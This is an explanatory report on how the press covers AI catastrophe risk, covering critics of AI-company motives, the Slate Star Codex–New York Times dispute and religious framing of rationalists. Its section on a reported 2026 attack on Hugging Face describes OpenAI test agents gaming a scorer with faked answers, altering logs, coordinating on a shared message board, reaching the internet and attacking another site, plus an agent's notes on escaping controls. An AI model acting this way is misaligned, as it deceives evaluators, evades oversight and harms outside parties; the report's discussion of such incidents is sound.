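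Big Technology fairly points out that people who leave AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with advocacy groups by speaking out, though it adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. Two million dollars would also be a lot to risk for those opportunities.

Amodei is the best example of a leader whose fears came before his company. Alexander reproduces a 62-page debate about strategy among Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, dated 27 October 2013. At the time, OpenAI did not exist and Amodei did not work in the technology industry, so he had no product to advertise. Altman is a harder case. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and asked governments to regulate it. He also hoped that regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". That June,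 he said that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Alexander quotes that remark, but Seymour could also use it to support his argument.

Alexander presents strong evidence against a plot, but Serazio never alleged one, and a long-held belief can still become a sales pitch. Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, had suggested a coalition of AI companies to avert an arms race. He told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money. If Hedley remembers correctly, at least one executive saw such safety plans as a distraction from fundraising. Alexander also describes Amodei in those years as anxious to the point of paranoia, constantly insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. Thickstun may therefore be right that the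 caution over GPT-2 helped OpenAI's image, even if some of the people who urged it were simply frightened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attack. OpenAI had given the agents a lot of time to work on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, some of which may have been impossible. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. They used a file-sharing system as a message board, got onto the internet, and attacked Hugging Face most intensively between 11 and 13 July.

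OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They identified about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. They found that the agents could already fake the answers to the test and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting the fakes. Newton and others had reported that the agents were after the answers themselves. The investigators had access to the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI limited their work to the events of 7 to 13 July.

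Newton wrote his column in late July, before these reports came out. He opens by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. He had posted on Bluesky about a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's controls. Reuters could not establish whether the notes had anything to do with the attack. The hostile replies alarmed him, and he answers three of them. The people he quotes are pseudonymous Bluesky users, so the column is poor evidence about how reporters behave.

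Coffee Indiana thought the attack was basically a marketing pitch. Newton calls this ridiculous because OpenAI lost control of its models and failed to notice for days, and law enforcement got involved. He compares the suspicion to the claim that climate scientists are in it for the money. The record supports Newton against the idea that OpenAI staged the attack. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI took responsibility, and that Hugging Face's chief executive then publicly demanded OpenAI's complete records.

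Newton also considers a better argument, that OpenAI gains by presenting a security failure as proof of how capable its models are, but he doubts that the gain is worth the risk. Some professionals disagreed with him on this point. In the Hindustan Times article, the newspaper's technology editor, Vishal Mathur, wrote that nobody had cared about the break-in until OpenAI's announcement. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called that announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

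But Hutchins's criticism was more alarming than most of the headlines. He said the real story was that OpenAI had recklessly reduced the guardrails, run the models in badly sealed environments and failed to watch them closely. OpenAI's August report supported his last point, because it showed that the company had not known about the breach until a week later. Mathur had guessed that the guardrails were off, and wrote that if they weren't, the bigger concern would be that OpenAI had lost control of its testing environment. OpenAI had in fact both weakened the guardrails and lost control of the environment.

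The second reply was that the models have no agency. A user called Archer told Newton that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". Newton answered that a company can be responsible for its models and still not fully control them. Seymour makes the same argument as Archer more carefully in Jacobin. He says a language model is a fixed function with no inner life and no persistence over time, and its "goals" are only patterns that observers describe, as with a thermostat. He concedes that treating models as if they had goals predicts their behaviour well in a range of tested circumstances.

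This objection to step 4, on power-seeking, would matter if it were right, but the July attack weakens it. The agents could read what others had written on the message board, which gave the group a persistence that a single model lacks. They also took on intermediate tasks that nobody had assigned, such as working out how the scorer operated and altering the logs of their actions. OpenAI wrote that they had acted in ways "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Step 4 requires only this sort of behaviour, whether or not the agents wanted anything. Still, OpenAI had prompted the models to behave like hackers, and they were after a passing grade, which is a much smaller step than seeking power over people.

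Finally, a user called Geoff said that the model "was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Newton thinks this is irrelevant, and that people should worry more if models act out the science fiction in their training data. The cause of the behaviour does matter to engineers, because they could remove the stories from the training data if those were the cause. OpenAI's account suggests a different one. Its models learn by trial and error to earn a reward, and sometimes earn it in ways nobody intended. Thorstad's tomato-watering agent had the same problem, which removing science fiction from the training data would not fix.

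Thickstun had a more substantial reason for calm. He expects computer systems to become more secure if attackers and defenders have comparable AI. They did not in July, when Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model because safety restrictions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models kept it from using them to analyse the attack.

### What the "denialists" deny

The political scientist Yascha Mounk writes in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* that prestigious outlets such as *The New York Times* and NPR have run some smart assessments of AI, but that a "depressingly large share" of their coverage is denial. He distinguishes three forms. Some articles call AI incompetent and dwell on its errors. Others call it a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper for a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Others say its economic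 effects will be small.

Mounk accepts that chatbots predict the next word, but says this does not make their abilities disappear. He also argues that large economic gains take time because firms and professions must reorganise first. Yet the only article he names is Jia Tolentino's *New Yorker* essay, in which she calls AI "frankly gross to me" and admits that she has never used ChatGPT. The admission is embarrassing, but it comes from a personal essay, and Mounk gives no count, so his "large share" is an impression.

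All three forms concern what AI can do and how much it will change things. Mounk mentions war, pestilence and the obsolescence of the human race near the start and then drops them, so his essay is weak evidence that the press dismisses catastrophic risk. A critic can doubt AI's abilities and still take its dangers seriously. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus says Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon but gave a plausible and disconcerting account of two leading companies. Thickstun, by contrast, says language models are getting good at finding security flaws but sees no reason for alarm.

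Doubts about capability are relevant to step 1, but they need regular checking. In the draft he wrote in summer 2025, Marcus was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later, hundreds of language models spent days breaking into another company without OpenAI's staff knowing.

### Motives and the size of the risk

In July, OpenAI was almost the only source on what its agents had been doing, so a reporter had good reason to mention the planned share sale and look for outside confirmation. METR and Redwood later supplied some, within the dates OpenAI had set. Neither the sale nor the lobbying is evidence about whether AI systems will pursue aims their makers did not choose. The claims that models have no goals, or are too incompetent to be dangerous, are relevant to that question and would need answering even if no company had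 ever made money from AI.

In September, the news site Zeteo published an essay by Soares arguing that the threat was real, alongside *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026). Marx, a technology critic, argues that stories of rogue agents bring publicity and impress investors, which could be true even if Soares is right about the danger. But Marx also says that the environmental damage done by the companies is the greater threat, and that comparison requires some estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

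## What was the dispute between the New York Times and Slate Star Codex?

In February 2021 Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, accused the *New York Times* of misrepresenting him to punish him for objecting to its plan to print his surname. AI was a small part of the dispute, but many of the people who took his side also worried about AI, and three years later some of them were still warning each other not to talk to the *Times* reporter.

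### The article that did not appear

In 2020 Alexander was a practising psychiatrist who blogged under his first and middle names. That June Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the *Times*, told him he was planning a story on Slate Star Codex. Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz had described "a mostly positive piece" about a gathering place for people in tech that had been ahead of others on parts of the coronavirus pandemic. But Metz had also worked out Alexander's surname and meant to print it. Alexander asked the paper to promise not to, gave it very little time to answer, and then deleted all 1,557 of his posts. About half a million people read the protest he posted in their place.

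Alexander's readers campaigned for him with a petition at *dontdoxscottalexander.com* (to "dox" people is to publish identifying details about them against their wishes), which urged the editors to respect his request. Between 7,500 and 8,000 people signed, including Steven Pinker. Other readers cancelled their subscriptions. Alexander had also asked readers to email a technology editor at the paper, assuming that editors had staff to sort their mail, and the editor's work inbox received hundreds or thousands of messages. Metz later wrote that he woke the next morning to "a torrent of online abuse", and that readers had shared his address and phone number on Twitter.

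The *Times* did not run the story that year. In January 2021 Alexander started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, under his full name, Scott Siskind, having left his job to keep his employers out of the affair. In his post *Still Alive*, he told his supporters that their conspiracy theories were false. He said a reader had recommended Slate Star Codex to a reporter, who had followed it up. He apologised for the emails and said he had "no remaining beef" with the paper, since it had decided not to publish. But on 13 February the *Times* published the story under the headline "Silicon Valley's Safe Space".

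### Was it wrong to name him?

In *The Framers and the Framed*, on his blog The Scholar's Stage, Tanner Greer complained that people were arguing about at least seven questions as though they were one. These included whether the paper should have named Alexander, whether the article misrepresented him and his readers, and, if so, whether it did so out of malice or for some more mundane reason. Greer was not neutral, since the petition's organisers thank him by name, but his distinctions are useful because someone can think the article was bad and also think that Alexander expected too much privacy.

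Greer had no doubt that the paper was wrong on the first question. Therapists are supposed to avoid treating people with whom they have some other relationship, and a devoted reader or enemy who came to Alexander's clinic would already have had one with him. Alexander also had a personal reason for staying anonymous. Early in his career he had blogged under his real name. An interviewer for a job he badly wanted found the blog and asked whether it showed he was unprofessional, and he got no training post that year. He admitted in January that he had no strong proof of danger, and that anonymity had mostly let him feel "safe and comfortable".

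Metz gave his side three years later, in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. The rationalist blogger Zack Davis, writing as ZMD, asked him on 16 March 2024 what public interest publishing Alexander's surname had served. Metz replied that Alexander was influential and so worth writing about, and that the paper withholds facts about such people only for a very good reason, for example if they are in a war zone. He called the ethics of psychiatry "his issue, not mine". Metz also said he had found the name in less than five minutes; a New Statesman writer (2020) had needed about thirty.

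The fact that someone could find Alexander's surname from the blog in five minutes matters less than Metz suggests, because Alexander was mainly worried that patients who searched for his surname would find the blog. He had deliberately made that difficult by leaving up old material under his real name for casual searchers to find. A *Times* profile containing both names would have made the blog easy to find within a day. Influence is a good reason to write about a blogger, but it doesn't explain what readers would have learned from his surname.

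It is also unclear whether the *Times* had a firm rule. Four of its journalists wrote to Alexander to explain the policy, and each gave a different explanation. *The New York Times's Inconsistent Standards Drove Slate Star Codex To Self-Cancel*, by Robby Soave in Reason, made the same point in June 2020. The question was no longer urgent by the time the *Times* published its article, because Alexander had already published his name himself.

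### What Metz wrote about AI

Metz's critics quoted him at length, but few of the passages they chose mention AI. In his opening list of the blog's subjects, AI comes last, after science, medicine, philosophy and politics. He calls Yudkowsky a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher". He writes that DeepMind founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis shared the rationalists' belief that AI could turn against humanity, and so felt they were among the few people prepared to build it safely.

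Scott Aaronson, who had spent many hours helping Metz with the story, objected to both descriptions. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) said readers would have thought differently of Yudkowsky if Metz had mentioned that established experts such as Stuart Russell credit Yudkowsky with a central role in AI safety. He thought the DeepMind sentence made concern for safety seem "vaguely sinister", and suggested that Metz write instead about voices urging caution amid Silicon Valley's mad rush to invest.

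Aaronson's version is just as slanted, in the opposite direction. Metz at least makes the point Seymour made about OpenAI in 2026, that people who fear the technology can talk themselves into building it. Neither version includes a reason why an AI system might turn against humanity, and neither do the other passages that Aaronson and Soave quote. Metz doesn't reject the idea, so this isn't quite dismissal. He treats it as a fact about the people who hold it, a habit Filan noticed in magazine profiles.

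The finished article left out the rationalists' early warnings about covid, although Metz had told Aaronson in June 2020 that those warnings were part of what drew him to the story. The omission may have affected how readers judged the group. Aaronson wondered whether readers who knew the rationalists had been right about covid would have been so quick to smile at their worries about the more remote future. His question is fair, because spotting a pandemic in February 2020 is better evidence of good judgement about AI, though only modest evidence, than the group's living arrangements, and the article did mention that Aaronson had stayed in a rationalist group house.

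### The passages Alexander disputed

Aaronson found the article disjointed but thought its thesis was that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed in a sense, since teaching people to think for themselves will lead some of them to bad ideas, but he judged the benefit worth the risk. He complained that Metz had left out the people whom rationalism had led away from such beliefs, including readers whom Alexander had talked out of voting for Trump.

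The passage that caused the most anger concerns Charles Murray, the political scientist who proposed a link between race and IQ in *The Bell Curve*. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post. In the next sentence, he wrote that Alexander had pointed out in another post that Murray believes Black people are genetically less intelligent than white people. Most readers would conclude that Alexander agrees with Murray about race.

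The first of those posts, from May 2016, is about poverty. The notes to *Patrons Only*, a podcast episode on the affair, link to it. Alexander wrote in the post that he and Murray both doubted whether a 55-year-old truck driver in Kentucky could learn to code, and both favoured a guaranteed basic income. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, he called the juxtaposition "a weirdly brazen type of falsehood for a major newspaper".

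When Davis put this to him, Metz agreed that a person can quote a writer on one subject without sharing the writer's other views. But he insisted that what he had written was true. He said that Alexander and his community often discussed race and IQ, with a lot of "dancing around those areas", and that the published story left out much of the reporting behind it.

Some commenters on the interview sided with Metz. One argued that Alexander does hold roughly the view the passage suggests, that an email leaked after publication had confirmed it, and that a poor citation for a true claim is a minor fault. This commenter also found it strange to be so indignant about an accusation one knows to be true. Another noticed that Alexander's rebuttal also relies on suggestion, because it explains the context of each post and calls the implication false but doesn't say what he thinks about race and IQ.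 A third thought Davis had made the 2016 post sound too innocent, because it does discuss heredity and earning power, and said Metz could simply have quoted the whole paragraph.

Alexander's defenders in the thread replied that his private remarks were hedged and followed surveys of expert opinion. One of them conceded that a reader could plausibly infer that Alexander believes in some genetic differences between groups. He said this was still a narrower belief than Metz had implied, and that Alexander insists that whether such differences exist should not change how anybody is treated.

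The commenters who backed Metz may well be right about Alexander's opinions, but the passage is still bad because it gives readers no reason to believe what it suggests. Someone who rejects Murray's views on race is about as likely to agree with him about basic income as someone who shares them, so Alexander's agreement on basic income is almost no evidence that he shares Murray's views on race. A reader who came away with the right belief got there by trusting the *Times*. One commenter said that a newspaper without space for the evidence should leave out the accusation, which seems right here.

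The other disputes are smaller. Metz wrote that Alexander had described "some feminists as something close to Voldemort", the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander replied that he had meant a specific group who, he believed, had taunted people until they were suicidal. By 2017 he had crossed out the line and added a plea to stop taking it out of context. Metz's sentence is accurate because it says "some", but out of more than 1,500 posts he chose a line that Alexander had withdrawn.

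On women in technology, Metz linked one of Alexander's posts to the memo that got James Damore fired from Google in 2017. He described the memo as blaming the shortage of women in technical jobs on biological differences, "not anything else". In Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, Soave pointed out that Damore had hedged with phrases such as "may in part explain". Metz's description looks like a plain error, so Aaronson was too generous in writing that the article made no false statements. Alexander said he believed that girls lose interest in computing by high school, and that he had written that there was no average difference in ability.

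Metz also connected the blog to Peter Thiel, the investor and Trump supporter, and to others on the right in Silicon Valley. Alexander said he had met Thiel once, at a party, and exchanged about two sentences with him. The economics writer Noah Smith noted in Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* that after years of Slate Star Codex the industry's leaders had backed the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Trump from their platforms, so any right-wing influence "has yet to show up in the data". Greer thought the claim of influence also helped justify disrupting Alexander's life, because the more power he had over big companies, the easier the disruption was to defend. By 2024 Metz had a better example of the blog's influence than any his critics had disputed. He reminded Davis that OpenAI had mentioned Slate Star Codex in its response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk, which suggests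 that Metz should have focused more on the blog's influence on AI companies from the start.

Much of the rest of the anger was about tone. Aaronson disliked the description of rationalist thinking as "cold" and the quotation marks around "Bayesian reasoning" (a standard method of revising beliefs in the light of evidence). He also disliked the statement that the blog "vanished" when Metz approached its author, which made his protest sound like an attempt to escape. Aaronson objected to the phrase "astoundingly verbose" as well, but the full phrase in the article's opening, which Soave reproduced, is "erudite, funny, strange and astoundingly verbose". Aaronson's omission of the praise was a small instance of what he accused Metz of doing to Alexander.

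### Was it revenge?

Alexander's view of the *Times*'s motives changed within weeks. In January he wrote that nobody at the paper bore him ill will, at least at first, and that the story had probably not begun as an attack. In February he wrote that the paper had misrepresented him in retaliation for his public objection to its policy, and that he suspected its editors had pressured Metz into writing the piece. His evidence was thin, since it consisted of people "in the know" warning him the paper would do this and the paper then publishing something negative. Matthew Yglesias called the article "terrible" in the Slow Boring post *Slate Star Codex*, but still thought Alexander's view of it was too conspiratorial.

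Greer called talk of a hit job "silly and conspiratorial". He quoted what he considered the best defence of the paper, by the journalist Elizabeth Spiers. She argued that people at the *Times* barely knew the blog existed, that the reporter was probably working on six other stories, and that only someone inside a very small circle could imagine the newsroom was out to get Alexander.

One writer who had moved in the same circles for years didn't find the article especially objectionable, and asked readers to consider the episode from Metz's side. A reporter proposes an ordinary profile, the subject deletes his life's work to keep his name out of it, and a crowd turns on the reporter. The writer argued that any competent journalist would then wonder what on the blog a psychiatrist might not want his patients to read, and that the posts about race and feminism were an obvious place to look.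 In January, Alexander described how the paper had switched to interviewing people who hated him after he deleted the site. His contacts in the news business had told him the reporters might simply have thought he had something to hide.

This reading is also speculative, but it requires no plot, and Metz could still have been angry. The philosopher Kenneth Pike suggested in Quillette's *Scott Alexander, Philosopher King of the Weird People* that the online abuse may have influenced the article's tone. None of this excuses the Murray passage, because a reporter with an innocent reason to look for embarrassing posts still has to describe them properly.

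Greer preferred a more mundane explanation. He argued that journalists have to reduce a subject to a frame, and that a writer who expects internet subcultures to breed extremists will find extremists. He thought the *Times* made this worse, citing a former editor there who recalled reporters scrambling to match their stories to what staff called "the narrative". That editor joined the paper in 2004 and worked on film coverage, so his account doesn't show what happened with this article. If Greer is right, even a well-meaning reporter could make the same mistake about AI by framing it as a story of "tech and extremism" or "tech and hype".

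### "Don't talk to journalists"

The affair changed how some people dealt with the press. On the day the article appeared, Aaronson said he would keep talking to reporters, even Metz. He had told Metz all fourteen things he later complained were missing or distorted, so he couldn't think what he should have done differently. Two days later, he announced that he would no longer work with Metz, even on a story about quantum computing, because that would reward bad journalism, though he would still talk to other reporters (Aaronson 2021, *Archive for February, 2021*). One of his readers went further and advised treating an interview like a conversation with the police.

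Metz kept covering AI, and in 2025 he wrote about Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference centre in Berkeley, so the dispute stayed relevant to people whose main concern was AI. Davis met him at a protest held by Pause AI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful systems. Friends told Davis that it could make sense to talk to journalists, but not to Metz. One commenter on Davis's interview with Metz described an older recorded conversation in which Metz kept asking who had met Thiel and showed no curiosity about anything else he heard. The commenter suspected that Metz's book about AI had missed the discovery that models improve predictably as developers make them bigger for the same reason.

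A disagreement about the journalist Kelsey Piper most resembles the complaint about AI coverage. Metz wrote that Piper, herself a rationalist, felt that discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair, and that he needed to prove statistically which side was right. Piper told Davis that she and Metz had been discussing whether the blog was a gateway to right-wing extremism. She had suggested that Metz check, for instance by looking at Alexander's annual reader survey, because she thought journalists had a duty to work out what was true, not just find one person on each side. Metz said that he had checked everything with her before publication and that she objected only afterwards.

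Reporters covering AI risk face the same choice of whether to quote a believer and a sceptic or find out if the argument holds. Piper's approach was practical here because thousands of readers had answered the survey. It is harder to apply to a forecast about machines that don't exist yet, but a reporter can still say which step of the argument the sceptic rejects.

The affair is much weaker evidence about how the press as a whole treats AI catastrophe. Davis told Metz that he and others he knew had found two *New Yorker* pieces about their circle much fairer, and one of them, "Among the AI Doomsayers" (2024), was about the fear of AI catastrophe. Metz replied that he had not read that one and that the magazine had been unfair to his point of view. Some commenters were still quick to generalize from Metz to journalists, and one claimed that reporters "really are like this". Another reminded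 the thread that Alexander had warned against judging a group by its worst member. A third followed a link offered as proof that Metz had been sneering at AI risk and found that the article did not mention AI risk.

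## Is it fair to describe the movement as a religion or a cult?

Metz said little about AI in his article on Slate Star Codex. His August 2025 article on the rationalists was mainly about their fear of AI, which he described in religious terms.

### The temple in Berkeley

Metz's *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (*New York Times*, 4 August 2025) describes Lighthaven, a gated former hotel of five buildings in Berkeley. A company owned by Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had bought it about three years earlier for $16.5 million. According to a legal complaint, the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a creator of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of stealing $8 billion from his customers. A court settlement returned Bankman-Fried's share.

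Much of Metz's article is about the influence of the rationalists and effective altruists. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel in 2010, and Google bought the company less than four years later for $650 million. Board members with ties to the two movements briefly removed Altman from OpenAI in late 2023. The movements have put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies, laboratories and think tanks. People who use ChatGPT have good reason to want to know this, and even some of Metz's critics on LessWrong agreed that it was a legitimate story.

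They objected to the religious vocabulary. Metz twice called Lighthaven a "temple" and compared the weekly discussion of *The Sequences*, Yudkowsky's essays on how to think clearly, to a Bible study. He wrote that the tech industry was reckoning with the rationalists' beliefs "whether they are right or wrong in their near-religious concerns about A.I." Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theology professor, told him that religion is text, story and ritual, and that all of it applied here. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, said that the movement would not have to be much more "cult-y" to count as a cult.

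Metz never called the group a cult in his own words. But he didn't explain why the rationalists think AI might destroy humanity, and he quoted nobody who disputes that it might. The closest he came to an explanation was a line from a speech at the group's winter ceremony, in which the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan warned that "100 percent of the children will die" if people fail to deal with threats such as AI.

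One commenter on LessWrong thought rationalists were reading "near-religious" too narrowly. Many *Times* readers are religious, and to them the phrase could just mean that the concern is about the end of the world and makes heavy moral demands. That is possible, but at least one reader took a harsher meaning from the article. A summary of *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) posted online that October says that Metz describes a "cult-like group" whose main belief is that AI will become a good or evil god. One summary is little evidence of how *Times* readers in general understood the article, but it shows how easily a reader can mistake Epstein's remark for Metz's own finding.

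### "That's an argument"

Davis, who had questioned Metz about the earlier article, met him again on 12 August and published the transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. Davis said the phrase "their concerns about A.I." would have been perfectly informative without the word "near-religious". Metz replied that he writes for lay readers, who need to understand that nobody knows how today's technology would get to the point of destroying humanity. He called the belief that it will "a leap of faith" and pointed out that people in the community use the same religious language or stronger.

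Davis was more troubled by the article's audio commentary, where Metz said there was no hard evidence that AI would soon match the human brain and called the claim "an argument based on faith". Davis objected that people had written hundreds of thousands of words giving their reasons. Metz replied, "That's an argument," and added that "we don't know how to get there." Davis asked whether he understood the difference between an uncertain argument and a leap of faith.

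As an example of evidence, Davis mentioned METR's measurements of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a person. At the time, METR had found that this length was doubling every seven months. Metz reasonably replied that METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down, and that trends sometimes stop. He also mistakenly said the trend lines were logarithmic and not exponential, but anything that doubles at regular intervals is growing exponentially.

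Davis then made the best point in the interview, telling Metz that it would have been great if he had put his last reply in the article. "We don't know how to get there" is an objection to step 1 of Carlsmith's argument, that developers will become able to build such systems, and readers can weigh it against the trend. Readers who are told that the argument rests on faith will conclude that there is nothing to weigh.

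They also disagreed about Hinton, whose departure from Google Metz had been the first to report. Hinton has said that his impression puts the threat above 50%, and Davis remarked that Hinton clearly didn't get this from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. Metz said that he had challenged much of what Hinton said, and that many of Hinton's students disagree with him. Davis accepted this but thought that if clever, well-informed people are on both sides, a reporter who says only one side relies on faith is taking a position. Metz said he was "pointing out a key part of the debate".

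Metz could have answered that people who predict something unprecedented within a year or two need better evidence than people who doubt them. That would be a fair reply to confident forecasts of that kind. But a reporter who thinks "nobody knows" has no grounds for telling readers that the danger is remote.

### The letter and the brick

On 20 August Davis sent Metz a long email, which Davis later published with the transcript of a group conversation. Metz was writing a book about the movement, and Davis wanted him to understand why its ideas had spread. Davis admitted making the religious comparison too, in a diary at 17: "Dreams of a technotopia are a lot like religious stories of salvation". Davis now considered the comparison the default reaction of an educated layman, and a poor guide to whether a new kind of event will happen.

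The letter cites as evidence the career of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who has long predicted a "singularity". Kurzweil fits the story of a techno-religion much better than Yudkowsky does, yet he did not inspire a comparable movement. Davis thought Yudkowsky succeeded because people fluent in science and technology found his reasoning credible. Michael Vassar, a friend of Davis's who used to run Yudkowsky's nonprofit, gave a less flattering explanation. He said that Kurzweil's predictions had come true while Yudkowsky had no similar record, and that apocalyptic warnings get attention faster than correct predictions do. Neither of them tested his explanation, and ideas that engineers find credible can still be wrong.

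Davis also disputed Metz's claim on a 2021 podcast that "because we don't know, we can make any claim we want" about the future. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance can give only 30% to all other outcomes, and about seven in ten such forecasts should come true. Davis argued that people can also give probabilities to things that have never happened, including an AI catastrophe, and that readers who understand weather forecasts and betting odds could follow this. Someone who thinks powerful AI is a long way off is also making an uncertain argument about the future, so "That's an argument" isn't a reason to dismiss only one side.

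Metz replied the next morning that Davis had explained the position well and that he wanted to explain it to others. He added that some people hold different positions, which are "worth representing, too". It was a reasonable answer, although his August article had included hardly any of the reasoning on either side. He suggested that they all meet to discuss it.

They met on 2 October, with Vassar and Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the same nonprofit. Metz said a brick could fall on his head when he walked out of his house, and asked how likely AI was to kill him that day. Taylor made a rough estimate. If superintelligence arrives at a random moment in the next hundred years, the chance that it arrives today is about one in 36,500, and you multiply that by the chance that it kills you. If the second chance is 10% (which is not Taylor's figure), the result is one in 365,000. About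 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, or roughly one in three million people each day, so by this method AI would be the greater danger.

The method assigns the same chance to today as to a day in 2090, and Taylor admitted it wasn't exactly right. Davis thought it very unlikely that a secret laboratory already had such a system. So Metz was probably right to worry more about the traffic that day, but the warnings are about systems that do not exist yet.

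Metz insisted that bricks are real and this AI was hypothetical. Davis and Vassar answered that the particular brick about to fall as he left his house was hypothetical too. They had a point, but anybody can check an estimate of how often accidents happen against records, whereas an estimate for AI catastrophe depends entirely on the reasoning behind it. That is a reason to trust the AI estimate less and to examine its reasoning more closely.

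### What resembles a religion

Some people in the movement make the comparison with religion themselves. Royster's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* describes the December 2025 ceremony, where nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall. The lights gradually dimmed as the songs and speeches grew darker, then came up again. Raymond Arnold, who founded the holiday in 2011, whispered from the stage, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He has described his role as "village priest". One LessWrong user called the Solstice the most church-like thing they had seen outside a church.

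Epstein bases his comparison with religion on doctrine in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an extract from his book *Tech Agnostic*. He calls Yudkowsky "a kind of prophetic hero" and treats Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong, as the movement's version of hell. In it, a future superintelligence tortures everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Metz had also cited the Basilisk, as "a Rationalist belief". But Epstein reports that Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and removed it from the site, which makes it an odd choice for the group's creed. Epstein's most literal example is a church for worshipping AI, which Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who hoped for a machine god, registered with the US tax authorities.

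Older beliefs about the end of the world are a closer match. Palladium compares modern fears of technological doom with Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment, and finds the psychological effects on believers remarkably similar. The beliefs themselves differ, because those Christians expected a permanent paradise. Scholars of religion also study the subject. The Immanent Frame's *The Future of the Religious Past* (2026) calls techno-religion in Silicon Valley counterintuitive, because sociologists had assumed that religion and technology do not mix.

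In the October conversation, Metz asked where the analogy breaks down. Davis accepted that members who argue about what the founder's text means are behaving like a religious group, and Taylor agreed that parts of *The Sequences* are mystical. But Davis said a reader can check whether a text appeals to reasoning and experiments or to divine revelation. Taylor thought it important that rationalists are willing to defend their views to people who accept nothing on faith.

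"Cult" is a harsher word than "religion" because it usually means that a leader controls the members and punishes dissent. Some of the best evidence for the label came from insiders. Davis said the movement had turned into a "doomsday cult" and complained that LessWrong's moderators had just banned one of its sharpest critics. Supporters had criticized Davis for talking to Metz at all. Taylor said that people on the forum were cheering for Yudkowsky and Soares's book instead of asking whether it was correct. These accounts are stronger evidence of pressure to conform than the existence of a choir or a reading group.

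Metz told them that people refused to speak to him every day and that this was "cult-like behavior". It could be, but many of them were refusing to speak to a particular reporter because of a particular article. Davis's theory was that Yudkowsky had been willing to talk to another *Times* reporter, Kevin Roose, for a profile, but not to Metz. Metz declined to comment on that.

Other facts count against the charge. Brennan told a reporter about parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct, because some rationalists work at Anthropic and others believe the company is part of the problem. A leader with real control over the group would not tolerate such a large disagreement. At the Solstice, a member who had directed an earlier one told Royster that she was "not as doomy as Ray", although she found his fears plausible. Arnold wrote afterwards that it would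 not be healthy to make AI pessimism the theme every year.

By autumn 2026 the word "cult" had spread well beyond Berkeley. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that the *New York Post* had called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and that a White House memo had accused it of preferring "shrimp over families". In September the newsletter The Dossier called it "a secular cult" in *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* The writer gives reasons for disliking the movement's ethics, such as its readiness to weigh animal suffering against human interests, but on AI the essay's opening offers only a remark about "apocalyptic prophecies". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are just strange enough for people to misunderstand them, and that it could explain them better.

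### The Zizians

Metz's article does not mention the Zizians, the group that best fits the word "cult". They formed around Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, a former participant in the Bay Area rationalist scene. According to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), police and prosecutors have linked the group to six deaths. One member died during an attack on a landlord in California in 2022, and the landlord was killed in January 2025. Another member's parents were shot dead in Pennsylvania. A US border agent and another Zizian died in a shootout in Vermont.

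Seven members were in jail in February 2026, and no case had gone to trial. HeadTopics' *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book* reports that everyone facing charges has pleaded not guilty, and that LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the label and denies that the group was a cult. Ngo reports in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* that prosecutors had not charged her with any of the killings as of November 2026.

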